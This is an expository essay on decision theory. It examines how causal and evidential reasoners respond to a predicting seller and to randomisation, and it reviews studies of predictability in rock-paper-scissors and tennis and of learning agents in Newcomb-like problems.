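On the forum, another reader said that mixed strategies were surely a standard part of causal decision theory. Oesterheld answered that the theory, as usually described, never requires randomising unless randomising itself has good effects. He suggested that the reader had in mind a version that requires ratifiability.

Philosophers disagree about which version is standard. Schwarz objects to the label "orthodox" for the view that an agent should use the beliefs he had before deliberating, and says he knows of nobody who has defended it. Gallow uses the same label for a view Armendt defends, that an act is permissible at a given time if it has the highest causal value at that time. On both views the coin is at best tied with a box, so Oesterheld is right that neither requires choosing the coin. The reader's version exists, but is closer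 to Harper's.

The game theory teacher had also asked how a buyer who can't randomise fits into standard game theory. Oesterheld replied that such a buyer doesn't fit, and that the theory is little help with such cases because they don't match its usual models. This is true of the stipulation that the seller is right 75% of the time whichever option the buyer chooses, because no pair of independent strategies can satisfy it. But the reply is slightly overstated, since a game theorist can still work out that this buyer's security level is zero and that he reaches it by declining.

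Some readers doubted that the case matters in practice, because anyone with a phone can generate random numbers. Others pointed out that a buyer may be too rushed to do so, or may face someone clever enough to predict the generator. Neal thinks it odd to forbid randomising in Newcomb's problem, since people often randomise in games. He adds that people facing the standard version typically have no reason to randomise, but the buyer in this case has a very good one. Oesterheld noted, however, that even someone who can use radioactive decay must first decide to consult it, and a seller may be able to predict that decision.

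## A seller who punishes the coin

Tossing the coin turned the buyer's average loss of 25 cents into a gain of 50 cents. But a seller who can foresee which box he will take may also foresee that he will toss a coin, or catch him doing it. She can then punish him for it, though her success depends on how she finds out.

### Watching for the toss

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who fills the boxes the day before the sale, as usual, based on which box, if any, she expects the buyer to buy. On the day of the sale she watches him, and if he tosses a coin, she empties both boxes before he buys. They imagine that she might even detect the brain activity of someone silently reciting a counting rhyme.

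If the seller always detects the toss, a buyer who tosses pays a dollar for an empty box. His toss causes the loss, so its causal value is −$1 and declining strictly dominates it, whereas in the original game the even mixture dominated declining. The buyer therefore has the same three acts to consider as he did without a coin, and his security level is back to zero. At least one box is still worth $0.50 or more to him, so he buys it without tossing.

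Even a slight chance that the seller will notice a coin toss is enough to deter a causal buyer. Suppose she notices a toss with probability d. An unnoticed toss is worth the average of the two boxes' causal values, which is at least $0.50, and a noticed one is worth −$1, so the chance of being caught lowers the value of tossing by at least 1.5d dollars. The better box is worth at least the average, so a causal buyer prefers it to the coin, even if he would otherwise have used the coin to break a tie. An evidential buyer is harder to deter. If the seller can only guess how the coin will land, tossing has a conditional value of 0.5 − 1.5d dollars, and he keeps tossing unless she catches at least a third of tosses.

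A causalist might object that nobody can watch a buyer this closely, but Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think such monitoring is less realistic than predicting his choice.

### Predicting the toss

Suppose instead that the seller can't touch the boxes today, but left both empty yesterday if she predicted that the buyer would toss a coin. Tossing is now a fourth act she can predict, and nothing the buyer does can change what is in the boxes.

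The proof that he buys no longer works, because it relied on at least one box being full. Let pT be his probability that she predicted a toss. The probabilities that B1 and B2 are full now sum to 1 + p0 − pT, where p0 is still his probability that she predicted no purchase. Declining is causally best only if neither box has more than a one-third chance of being full. The sum is then at most 2/3, so pT must be at least 1/3 + p0. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that a causal buyer who thinks the seller expected a toss may decline.

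To see where deliberation takes him, suppose she predicts perfectly. Let b1, b2 and t be his credences that he will buy B1 outright, buy B2 outright and toss. B1 is empty if she predicted B1 or a toss, so its causal value is

2 − 3(b1 + t),

and B2's is 2 − 3(b2 + t). A toss is worth the average of the two.

In equilibrium, b1 and b2 must equal a common value b. If b1 were larger, B2 would be worth more than B1, and he would have no reason to give B1 any credence. While the boxes are worth more than nothing, he gives no credence to declining, so b = (1 − t)/2 and each box is worth 0.5 − 1.5t dollars. That value reaches zero at t = 1/3. For larger t, the boxes must still be worth zero for him to remain in equilibrium, which requires b + t = 2/3. His credence in declining is then t − 1/3, and b reaches zero at t = 2/3.

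| Credence in tossing | Credence in each box | Credence in declining | Causal value of each box | Average payoff an onlooker expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | $0.50 | −$1.00 |
| 1/6 | 5/12 | 0 | $0.25 | −$1.00 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | $0 | −$1.00 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | $0 | −$0.83 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | $0 | −$0.67 |

The buyer can settle anywhere in this range, depending on where he starts. If he is evenly divided between the two boxes and has never thought of tossing, he is already in equilibrium. If he starts with equal credence in all four acts and revises by the Nash dynamics, he moves towards the third row. Every purchase he makes loses him a dollar, whether or not he tossed for it. The onlooker's figures improve in the last two rows only because the buyer sometimes declines.

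A less accurate seller produces the same pattern. If she is right 75% of the time and her mistakes are split equally among the other three acts, his credence that he will toss the coin can be anything from 0 to 3/4, and he may decline once it exceeds 1/2. Every purchase loses 50 cents on average.

So causal decision theory lets the buyer decline only if he thinks he might well toss the coin. If he declines and the seller predicts perfectly, she foresaw it and put $3 in each box, so declining is not ratifiable. Tossing is not ratifiable either, since a buyer who has decided to toss should expect two empty boxes and would rather keep his dollar.

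The seller loses some sales this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that she win them back by raising the prize when the buyer thinks both boxes are more likely to be empty. If he gives that a probability of p, he must think at least one box has a chance of (1 − p)/2 or more of being full. A prize of 3/(1 − p) dollars then guarantees him a box with a causal value of at least $0.50, as in the original offer. The prize is $6 at p = ½ and grows without limit as p approaches 1. A perfect predictor can promise any amount because she never pays. The 75% seller just described would break even at $6 and lose money above it.

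### Reading the odds

Suppose the seller knows the exact odds the buyer has chosen, but not how his coin will land. If he is certain to perform one act, she fills the boxes as usual. If he leaves the choice to chance, she fills neither box.

No mixture is ratifiable against this seller. Every mixture gives some probability to buying a box, but both boxes are empty once the buyer has adopted a mixture, so he would rather decline for certain. The unmixed acts aren't ratifiable either because, as in the original offer, a box he has decided against always looks better.

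The difficulty comes from a jump in the payoffs. B2 is worth $2 if the buyer supposes he will certainly buy B1, but −$1 if he supposes he will use a coin that picks B1 999,999 times in a million and B2 otherwise. When the seller predicted only whether the buyer would toss, the causal values changed by just three cents for each percentage point of the buyer's credence in tossing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer use much the same seller to make both points. She can behave the same way in both models, but the coin plays a different role in each. If tossing it is one of four acts, the buyer can be unsure whether he will do it, and his credences have an equilibrium, but there is no equilibrium if a mixture has to be the solution to his problem. Schwarz makes a similar distinction when he says that indecision may be the solution to a problem without being a further option.

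A defender of ratifiability could ask for a coin that the buyer can use without the seller predicting that he will use it. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the defender might as well say that problems like Newcomb's are impossible or irrelevant.

### When an equilibrium must exist

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study problems in which payoffs depend on both an agent's act and its policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses each act. They prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if payoffs vary continuously with the policy; if payoffs are discontinuous, one may not exist.

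With two acts, this follows because a continuous quantity can't change sign without passing through zero. Suppose the seller samples one box using the buyer's odds and puts $3 in the other. If the buyer takes B1 with probability q, B1 is worth 2 − 3q dollars and B2 is worth 3q − 1. B1's advantage is 3 − 6q, which falls continuously from $3 to −$3 as q rises from 0 to 1. It is zero at q = ½, where the mixture is ratifiable.

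With more acts, the proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof assigns each mixture a collection, made up of all the mixtures that use only acts that are best supposing the agent has adopted the original mixture. A mixture is ratifiable if it belongs to its own collection. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists if two conditions hold. First, each collection must contain every blend of its members, which is true here because a blend of best acts is as good as any of them. Second, an act that is best for a series of mixtures approaching a limit must also be best at the limit. Continuous payoffs ensure the second condition, but it fails when the seller reads the odds. As the buyer's coin approaches certainty of B1, declining remains the buyer's best reply, but at certainty the best reply is B2.

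Arntzenius needs continuity for the same reason, though he applies Brouwer's theorem to credences. In his example of a case that violates continuity, a perfect predictor pays a large sum to anyone whose final credences are not all 0 or 1, and nothing to anyone else. He thinks we can ignore such predictors because the laws of nature are plausibly continuous, and no physical system that obeys continuous laws could respond so abruptly.

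Even if he is right about physics, the seller can come very close. Suppose she draws two samples from the buyer's odds. If they differ, she leaves both boxes empty, and if they match, she fills the boxes according to the act they show. She will catch the million-to-one coin only about twice in a million tries, so the payoffs no longer jump. If the buyer takes each box with probability b and declines with probability 1 − 2b, B1 is full when both samples show B2 or both show declining. The boxes are worth the same as declining when

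b² + (1 − 2b)² = 1/3,

which gives b ≈ 0.24. The only ratifiable mixture therefore declines about 53% of the time, and it earns the buyer nothing on average. If she draws 100 samples and punishes any disagreement, the ratifiable mixture declines about 98.9% of the time. It gets closer to certain refusal as she draws more, although certain refusal is never ratifiable.

The theorem shows that a stable plan exists, but that plan may not be profitable. Against the seller who draws two samples, a buyer who took each box 10% of the time would gain an average of 19 cents. He couldn't ratify this plan, because each purchase would then gain him an average of 95 cents and he would want to buy more often. Bell and colleagues also note that the best policy may not be ratifiable.

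Jumps in the seller's predictions don't always rule out an equilibrium either. Suppose a profit-seeking seller knows the weights of the buyer's coin but can't punish mixing. Her prediction switches abruptly at one half, but the even coin is still ratifiable if she makes each prediction half the time at that point.

A punishing seller doesn't behave like a player in an ordinary game. If the players could choose freely, leaving both boxes empty would never be worse for her than filling one, so she would always do it and he would always decline. She makes sales only because he trusts her to leave both boxes empty in the circumstances she has announced and no others. The model that Bell and colleagues use allows for this because its environment can respond to a policy in any way, whereas players in a game give their best replies.

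### Whether the punishment is fair

In the comments on Oesterheld's January 2021 announcement of the paper, one reader objected to any predictor who foresees that an agent will randomise. The reader would allow a predictor to foresee the agent's act or, if the agent randomises, to draw a finite number of samples from the odds. The reader compared punishing randomisation itself to punishing someone for following a particular decision theory, or for feeling wistful while taking a box. Any theory loses in a problem built to punish it, the reader argued, so such problems can't show which theory is best.

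Oesterheld agreed that sampling would restore ratifiability. If the payoff depends only on the act and finitely many samples, the expected payoff varies continuously with the odds, so a ratifiable mixture exists. He mentioned one exception, an agent who cares more about avoiding some harm than about any amount of money. A predictor could draw two samples and inflict that harm if they differed. Any mixing would then carry a risk that no prize could offset.

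But he rejected the comparison with wistfulness. He argued that a distribution over acts is behaviour, and that an agent who can randomise chooses the distribution. A predictor who responds to it is doing the same kind of thing as one who responds to an unmixed act. He accepted that some uses of randomness should make no difference, such as picking at random which act to evaluate first when this doesn't affect what the agent does. He also thought that only theories requiring something like ratifiability break down when payoffs jump, and he didn't find those theories very plausible.

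Another reader pointed out that people can sometimes predict that someone will randomise, and that a theory looks worse if those who follow it lose money in such cases. The first reader answered that the line between fair and unfair problems is partly a matter of mathematical taste.

A further comment compared the punishing predictor to an examiner who deducts marks for crossings-out. A sensible student does the rough work on another sheet, then copies out a clean page. The visible method becomes part of the answer, and the student uses another method to produce it. The comment was meant as an objection to judging agents by how they decide, but the same thing happens when tossing the coin becomes a fourth act. The buyer has to decide whether to toss, and the seller predicts that decision like any other.

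The same commenter preferred rules that depend only on the chance of each act, and suggested two. Under the first, the predictor fills a box if the agent has less than a 50% chance of taking it. Under the second, the predictor fills it with a probability of one minus that chance. Neither rule has a special condition for randomising, but they affect the seller's offer very differently. Under the second, the even coin is ratifiable and earns $0.50. Under the first, no mixture is ratifiable. If both boxes have less than a 50% chance of being bought, both are full and the buyer has no reason ever to decline, so the two chances would have to add up to 1, which is impossible. If each chance is exactly 50%, both boxes are empty and he would do better to decline. If only one box has a chance of at least 50%, that box is empty and the other is full, so he would do better to buy the other. The first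 rule also leaves the buyer without a best plan. If he takes each box 49% of the time, he gains an average of $1.96, and he can always gain slightly more by moving closer to 50%, but at exactly 50% he loses a dollar.

So a rule can respect the distinction between what an agent does and how he decides, and still leave him without an equilibrium. Continuity guarantees an equilibrium, but it is hard to see why a jump in the payoffs should count as unfair. The forum member Vaniver, commenting on jaek's essay *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (2019), called the boundary between fair and unfair problems one of the big open questions in decision theory.

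### Choosing without an equilibrium

Schwarz takes problems without equilibria seriously, and he doubts that a theory can avoid them by evaluating only credences, as Arntzenius's does. He imagines that Death correctly predicts 60% of outright decisions, while Death's sister kills anyone who finishes deliberating unsure of what he will do. It seems better to pick a city than to end deliberation unsure, even though neither city is ratifiable.

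One response Schwarz considered was a backup rule for choosing among unstable options. *Dicing with death* suggests ranking them by how well the agent can expect to do in each state of decision or indecision. In Ahmed's case, where tossing the coin costs a small fee, deciding to toss ranks highest. Against a perfect seller who punishes the coin, deciding to decline is worth zero and deciding to buy or to toss is worth −$1, so a causal buyer who used this rule would decline. He would also decline the original offer if he had no coin and the seller could foresee how his indecision would end.

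The rule gets these results because it ranks decisions by their conditional values, as an evidential reasoner does. A causalist who adopts it can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that act is ratifiable there, but needs to explain why conditional value should matter only when no decision is ratifiable.

*Dicing with death* also gives a reason to distrust the intuition behind such a rule. Suppose the man in Damascus must give up his arms to use the coin. If he is sure he will toss it, he should think that going straight to Aleppo gives him the same chance of survival and lets him keep his arms. Tossing may seem rational only because we assume that some option must be, and going straight to either city clearly isn't. Declining the seller's offer could seem rational for the same reason, since a buyer who has decided to decline should think he would gain by buying a box instead.

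Schwarz also wonders whether a backup rule should sometimes override an equilibrium. In his Dionysos in Damascus, a traveller can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably predicted which:

| Traveller's choice | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Homs is the only ratifiable choice, because a traveller who has decided on it should expect −25 in either of the other cities. But travellers who go to Homs usually get −20, while those who go elsewhere usually get −1. Schwarz isn't sure what to say about this case. The traveller could defend Homs by saying that Dionysos had already made the alternatives worse, which is similar to how people defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

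The theory could instead evaluate groups of acts. If we suppose that the traveller will go to Aleppo or Damascus, with equal chances, each is worth −0.5 and Homs is worth −10, so the pair is ratifiable even though neither city is. Schwarz suggests choosing the best ratifiable group, then allowing any act in it if no state of indecision within the group is stable. This rules out Homs for the traveller, but it doesn't stop the buyer who has no coin from buying a box. If we suppose that he will buy one of the two boxes, with equal chances, each is worth at least $0.50 and declining is worth nothing.

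## Repeated play: rock-paper-scissors and buyers who learn

Few people will ever meet the seller, but plenty have played rock-paper-scissors for money. In the comments on Oesterheld's announcement, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Reflective Oracles*, turned the offer into a bet on that game. An opponent pays the player $6 when the player wins and takes $5 when he loses. The player knows from experience that he wins 30% of rounds against this opponent and loses 40%, with the rest drawn. On that record, he averages

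0.3 × $6 − 0.4 × $5 = −$0.20

per round. If he chose each throw at random with probability one third, he would win and lose equally often and average ⅓ × $6 − ⅓ × $5 = $0.33.

Let r, p and s be a causal reasoner's probabilities that the opponent will throw rock, paper and scissors. His own rock is then worth 6s − 5p dollars, his paper 6r − 5s and his scissors 6p − 5r. These values add up to $1 whatever he believes, so at least one throw is worth $0.33 or more, and he plays. An evidential reasoner declines if he expects his record to continue whichever throw he picks.

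The seller's accuracy is a fixed assumption in the original offer, but here the opponent's advantage reflects only how the player has played so far, and a player with a die can remove it. If he rolls the die in a fraction f of rounds and does as badly as before in the rest, he averages f/3 − 0.2(1 − f) dollars per round, which is positive once f is above 37.5%. So he should play if he has a die, and otherwise only if he can imitate one well enough.

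Repetition also gives a causal reasoner a reason to choose its throws carefully, because the opponent may learn from each throw and use what he learns in later rounds. This reason doesn't apply in the last round, or in any round against a seller who already has the buyer's source code.

### How predictable people are

If a third of rounds are draws, the player's expected winnings at Christiano's stakes fall by 5.5 cents per round for each percentage point by which the opponent's win rate exceeds the player's. The player breaks even when the difference is about six points.

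Good prediction programs have a bigger edge than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online bot that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) paid 52 students according to their results over 300 rounds against a program. The program had several simple predictors, one using the student's last throw, another the last two, and so on, and it followed whichever had done best in recent rounds. It beat more than 95% of the students. Against the 41 students who faced the version with five predictors, it won on average about 37 more rounds than it lost. One student won 47 rounds and lost 198.

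People did better against a different program in a larger online experiment. Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, analysed 298 players who completed 300 rounds and seemed to be paying attention. The program predicted each throw from the last two rounds and kept learning during play. On average, players lost 15.4 more rounds than they won, but the standard deviation was 28.1, so many won more than they lost.

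Human opponents are much less dangerous than an opponent who uses a statistical model to predict throws. Batzilis and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior in Strategic Settings*, studied 2.6 million rock-paper-scissors matches that people played on Facebook in 2007. Experienced players' win rate was only about 1.5 percentage points higher than their loss rate. Someone who replied optimally to the model's predictions would have won 41.66% of throws and lost 27.37%.

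| Opponent | Opponent's edge, in percentage points | Player's average per round at $6 and $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, if the player uses a die | 0 | $0.33 |
| Experienced Facebook player | 1.5 | $0.25 |
| Program of Arai and colleagues | 5.1 | $0.05 |
| Program of Wang and colleagues, five predictors | 12.5 | −$0.35 |
| Best reply to predicted Facebook throws | 14.3 | −$0.45 |
| Online bot | 15.6 | −$0.52 |

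The last column assumes that a third of rounds end in a draw. On these figures, a typical person without a die should accept Christiano's bet against another person but decline it against the better programs.

Most of the program's advantage came from how each throw depended on the ones before it. Favouring one throw explains only a little of it. Wang's students averaged about 107 rocks, 96 papers and 97 scissors, so an opponent who knew only those averages would always throw paper, for an edge of about three percentage points.

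The Facebook players had a similar weakness. Batzilis and colleagues found no significant departure from equal frequencies in 82% of the experienced players. But the app showed each opponent's past throws before a match, and nearly half of the experienced players reacted to them, for example by playing rock more often against opponents who had thrown a lot of scissors. An opponent who remembered his own past throws could have exploited this. Few seem to have done so, perhaps because the app didn't remind players of their own history.

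People also avoid repeating themselves. Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025), in *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors*, had 31 pairs play 480 games each while recording their brain activity. Random players would change their throw two thirds of the time. Many participants changed more often than that, whether they had just won, lost or drawn. A simple statistical model could predict most players better than chance. The recordings contained information about previous throws in players who lost their match overall but not in those who won, though a direct comparison gave little evidence that the groups differed.

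In a 2026 brain-imaging study, *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal in theory of mind brain regions during strategic social interaction*, 46 people repeated their previous throw 27.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random play. This seems a small departure, but suppose the other two throws are equally likely, at 36.3% each. After the player throws rock, his opponent can throw scissors, which beats paper and loses only to another rock. The player then averages

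0.274 × $6 − 0.363 × $5 ≈ −$0.17

per round, nearly as bad as the record in Christiano's example.

Arai and colleagues think players try to look random by switching abruptly between simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last throw. They found that players' results against the program recovered sharply at the same time as these switches, because what the program had learned no longer applied. Changing habits can therefore help for a while, but a player has to keep changing them faster than the opponent learns them.

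### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Professional athletes have more practice at being unpredictable, and more to gain from it. A tennis server chooses where to aim while the receiver tries to guess. If the server mixes as equilibrium requires, he wins the point equally often with each direction, since otherwise he would gain by choosing the better one more often. Researchers therefore compare the win rates to test whether servers mix this way.

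Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) compared win rates for left and right serves, using 3,216 serves from ten famous tennis matches. They found almost no significant differences, although players switched direction too often for their serves to be random. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, repeated the comparison with nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates fit the theory very closely, and women's somewhat less so.

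*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) suggests that these totals hide patterns. It studies ten of the best male servers of 2010–2015, counts serves at the receiver's body as a third direction, and analyses points where the server risks losing his service game separately from the rest. Win rates then differ significantly between directions, and servers use their best serves more often under pressure. When all points are pooled, the differences are not significant, as Walker and Wooders also found.

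A player can mix his choices evenly overall and still be predictable in particular situations, as John McEnroe was in the 1980 Wimbledon final. From the left side of the court, he served to Björn Borg's forehand about half the time overall, but only 20% of the time at 30–40, when losing the point would have cost him the game. By the end of the fourth-set tie-break, Borg was moving across before McEnroe had served.

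*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) also rejects equal win rates for most of the elite players studied, including Federer, Nadal and Djokovic. Its model allows a serve's success to depend on the score and on the directions of the previous two serves. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues estimate that the best choice of directions would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% if Djokovic didn't adapt. He eventually would, and they don't advise anyone to serve so predictably, but they find significant gains from mixed strategies that are harder to detect.

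The gains are so large partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of his service games. Anderson and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to players' mistaken beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths. So unequal win rates show that a server is using the wrong mixture, but not necessarily that the receiver can predict his next serve.

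Anderson and colleagues also review other sports, and report strong support for equilibrium play in soccer penalty kicks but strong evidence against it in baseball pitching and in American football teams' choices on first down. The penalty result is encouraging, but a player takes far fewer penalties than a tennis professional hits serves, so any pattern is harder for both researchers and goalkeepers to find.

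### A buyer who follows the frequencies

McEnroe's totals looked balanced, although Borg could often guess his next serve. A buyer who learns from experience can also have balanced totals while the seller often predicts his next choice, and this can cost him money in every round.

Suppose the seller repeats her offer each day and shows the buyer what was in both boxes after the sale. He buys whichever box she has filled more often so far, and B1 if they are tied. The seller knows this rule, so she always puts $3 in the box he won't buy and leaves the other empty.

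| Round | Times she has filled B1, B2 | He buys | She fills | His payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | B1 | B2 | −$1 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | B2 | B1 | −$1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | B1 | B2 | −$1 |
| 4 | 1, 2 | B2 | B1 | −$1 |

This pattern continues indefinitely. The buyer takes each box half the time and the seller fills each box half the time, as in the Nash equilibrium of the offer. But the buyer loses $100 over 100 rounds, whereas equilibrium play would have earned him $50 on average. Buying B1 every time against the same fillings would also have earned him 50 × $3 − $100 = $50.

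His payoff depends on how often the box he buys is full, which can't be worked out from how often he buys each box and how often she fills each one. If his purchases were independent of her fillings, he would buy a full B1 in about 25 rounds out of 100 and a full B2 in another 25. Instead, he never buys a full box. The equilibrium mixture protects a buyer because the seller can't match her fillings to his individual purchases. When he alternates, he buys each box just as often, but he loses that protection.

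Game theorists call the buyer's rule fictitious play. George Brown proposed it in 1951 as a way to solve games. Each player assumes the other will choose each move as often as they have in the past, and plays a best reply. Bell and colleagues note that Julia Robinson proved the same year that fictitious play reaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, and that Lloyd Shapley later found other games in which it never converges. Robinson's result applies when both players follow the rule, but this seller knows what the buyer will do next.

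The buyer also follows causal decision theory, given what he believes. His estimate of how often each box is full grows more accurate over time, and by that estimate at least one box is always worth $0.50 or more. He never considers whether a box is less likely to be full on the days he buys it.

A cleverer deterministic rule won't help the buyer if the seller knows it too, because she can work out his next purchase from the previous rounds and leave that box empty. This applies even if he notices that the fillings alternate and starts buying the box that is due to be full. If he buys every round, he loses a dollar each time. Since she fills one box per round, one of the two must have been full in at least half the rounds, so buying that box every time would have earned an average of at least $0.50 per round against the same fillings.

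### Learning with random draws

The buyer can protect himself by making his choice partly random. In 1957 James Hannan showed that a player can randomise so that his average payoff eventually comes close to what the best single act would have earned against the same sequence of moves, whatever his opponent does. Any shortfall is called regret. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later proved a similar guarantee for a smoothed form of fictitious play, in which an act that looks slightly better than the others is only slightly more likely to be chosen.

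For example, let n be the number of times the seller has filled B1 minus the number of times she has filled B2. Over 100 rounds, the buyer could buy B1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.235n)).

He then buys a box that is one filling ahead of the other about 56% of the time, and one that is ten ahead about 91% of the time. Suppose the seller knows this rule but not how each draw will come out, and always fills the box the buyer is less likely to buy. The fillings alternate as before. The buyer expects to gain $0.50 in a round when the boxes are level, and 3 × 0.44 − 1 ≈ $0.32 when one is ahead. Over 100 rounds he gains about $41 on average, instead of losing $100.

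She can't do much better by filling the boxes in some other order. With two boxes and payoffs between −$1 and $2, a standard bound for rules of this kind limits the expected regret over T rounds to

3 × √(T × ln 2 / 2) dollars,

if the buyer adjusts the constant in the rule to suit T. That is about $18 for 100 rounds and $177 for 10,000. As long as at least one box is full each time, the better box earns at least $0.50 per round. So the buyer can expect at least $32 in 100 rounds, and at least $0.48 per round in 10,000.

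A fair coin would guarantee him the full $0.50 from the first round, but learning can earn him more against a careless seller. If she fills B1 70% of the time whatever he does, a learner's average payoff approaches 0.7 × $3 − $1 = $1.10, compared with $0.50 from using the coin.

Neither method works if the seller can foresee each draw, since he then loses a dollar every round, as he did without randomising.

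Regret is also an odd measure of his mistake in that case. It compares what he earned with what another act would have earned given the same box contents, just as causal value compares acts while holding those contents fixed. The alternating buyer lost $100, and buying B1 every time would have earned $50 given the same contents, so his regret is $150. But if he had actually bought B1 every time, this seller would have left it empty every time, and he would still have lost $100.

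### Learners that go by their own payoffs

Another kind of learner ignores the box it didn't buy. It estimates the reward from each act, updates that estimate only when it takes the act, and mostly chooses the act with the highest estimate. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents through rewards, often uses such learners. Bell and colleagues study how they behave when somebody predicts their choices.

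The result depends on what the predictor can foresee. Bell and colleagues point out that a predictor who foresees acts with a fixed accuracy creates an ordinary learning problem. In the original offer, a learner that keeps trying all three acts would find that buying either box loses $0.25 on average and declining pays nothing, so it would stop buying. It would learn the conditional values from its own payoffs, without ever comparing them with the causal ones.

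Bell and colleagues mainly study predictors that respond to the odds with which the learner chooses each act but can't foresee which act it will draw. They prove that if these odds settle down, they can settle only on a ratifiable policy, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing only the acts that look best. If it were still choosing an act that was worse than another, its estimates would eventually show this and it would change its odds. A learner that stops exploring can get stuck more easily, because it may never find out that an act it has abandoned is better than the ones it still chooses, though those must still be equally good.

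This can prevent a learner from finding the best policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the learner's current odds of choosing each. A learner that keeps exploring can therefore settle only on taking both.

Something similar happens in the offer if the seller draws her prediction from the buyer's own odds. Suppose he takes each box with probability b and declines otherwise. Each box is full with probability 1 − b, so on average he earns

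2b × (3(1 − b) − 1) = 4b − 6b² dollars.

This is highest at b = ⅓, where he declines a third of the time and earns about $0.67. Because he sometimes declines, the seller sometimes predicts no purchase and fills both boxes. But a learner that declined this often would find that buying earns $1 on average and declining earns nothing, so it would buy more often. It can settle only on buying each box half the time, which earns $0.50.

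A learner's policy may never settle. Learners that Bell and colleagues call ε-greedy take the act that looks best, except in a small share of rounds when they try another at random. These learners can't settle in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy there is an even mixture and they never mix evenly.

Even so, the frequencies of a learner's acts may settle. Bell and colleagues prove that if an ε-greedy learner keeps taking several acts, each a positive share of the time, those acts must pay equally well when taken constantly. Against the seller who draws from the buyer's odds, constantly buying either box pays −$1 and constantly declining pays nothing, so the learner can't divide its time between buying and declining. Nor can it keep buying, because its occasional refusals would teach it that declining pays more. So if its frequencies settle, it must decline almost always.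 This learner mostly declines because it goes by its own payoffs, whereas the earlier buyer went by how often each box was full and lost a dollar every round.

Other learners, called softmax agents, favour acts with higher estimated value but keep some randomness, which they reduce over time. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which the only ratifiable policy, also the best one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. In thousands of simulated runs, the agents reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their odds, some learners also find the uniform mixture, which Christiano's player needs.

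But changing the payoffs can keep learners from settling. Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, against an opponent who uses the same odds as the learner. Neither softmax nor ε-greedy learners settled in the runs they report. The ε-greedy learners kept switching throws, taking longer to switch each time. Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners can't converge in this game. They prove that softmax learners almost surely never settle in a different problem with three acts, even though it has a ratifiable policy.

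### Agents that prepare for the worst

A learner can avoid some of these problems by evaluating whole policies instead of single acts. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, using a theory called infra-Bayesianism. The agent considers a set of possible models of its situation without having to assign them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the best expected payoff under the worst model. The cautious buyer who judged each box by the less favourable of two probability distributions reasoned similarly.

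One of their tests used Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and possibly $10 in the opaque one. If the predictor's accuracy is a and the agent takes one box with probability p, she predicts one box with probability p(2a − 1) + 1 − a. The policy's expected payoff is therefore

10 × [p(2a − 1) + 1 − a] + 1 − p dollars,

which increases with p when a is above 55%. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both below it. But Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. This test shows what happens when an agent evaluates policies, not that it can discover that someone is predicting it.

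Another experiment more closely resembles facing a seller whose methods are unknown. The agent chooses between two levers. One pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown, possibly hostile process can change these probabilities every round. Even if the first lever has been paying more, the agent always pulls the second, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its worst case was better than that of ordinary Bayesian agents, which average over models, weighting each by how probable they think it is. However, Aryal and colleagues gave those Bayesian agents extreme beliefs for illustration, and acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with evenly spread beliefs would also have chosen the second lever.

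The agent does learn in a further experiment with two levers. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In risky worlds, the better lever also has a chance of costing 1,000. The agent assigns probabilities to which lever is better, but not to whether the world is risky.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
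|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

Regret here means how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in. When most worlds were risky, the cautious agent did as well as a Bayesian with accurate beliefs and far better than one that wrongly expected safety. When most worlds were safe, it missed most of the available gains because of its caution.

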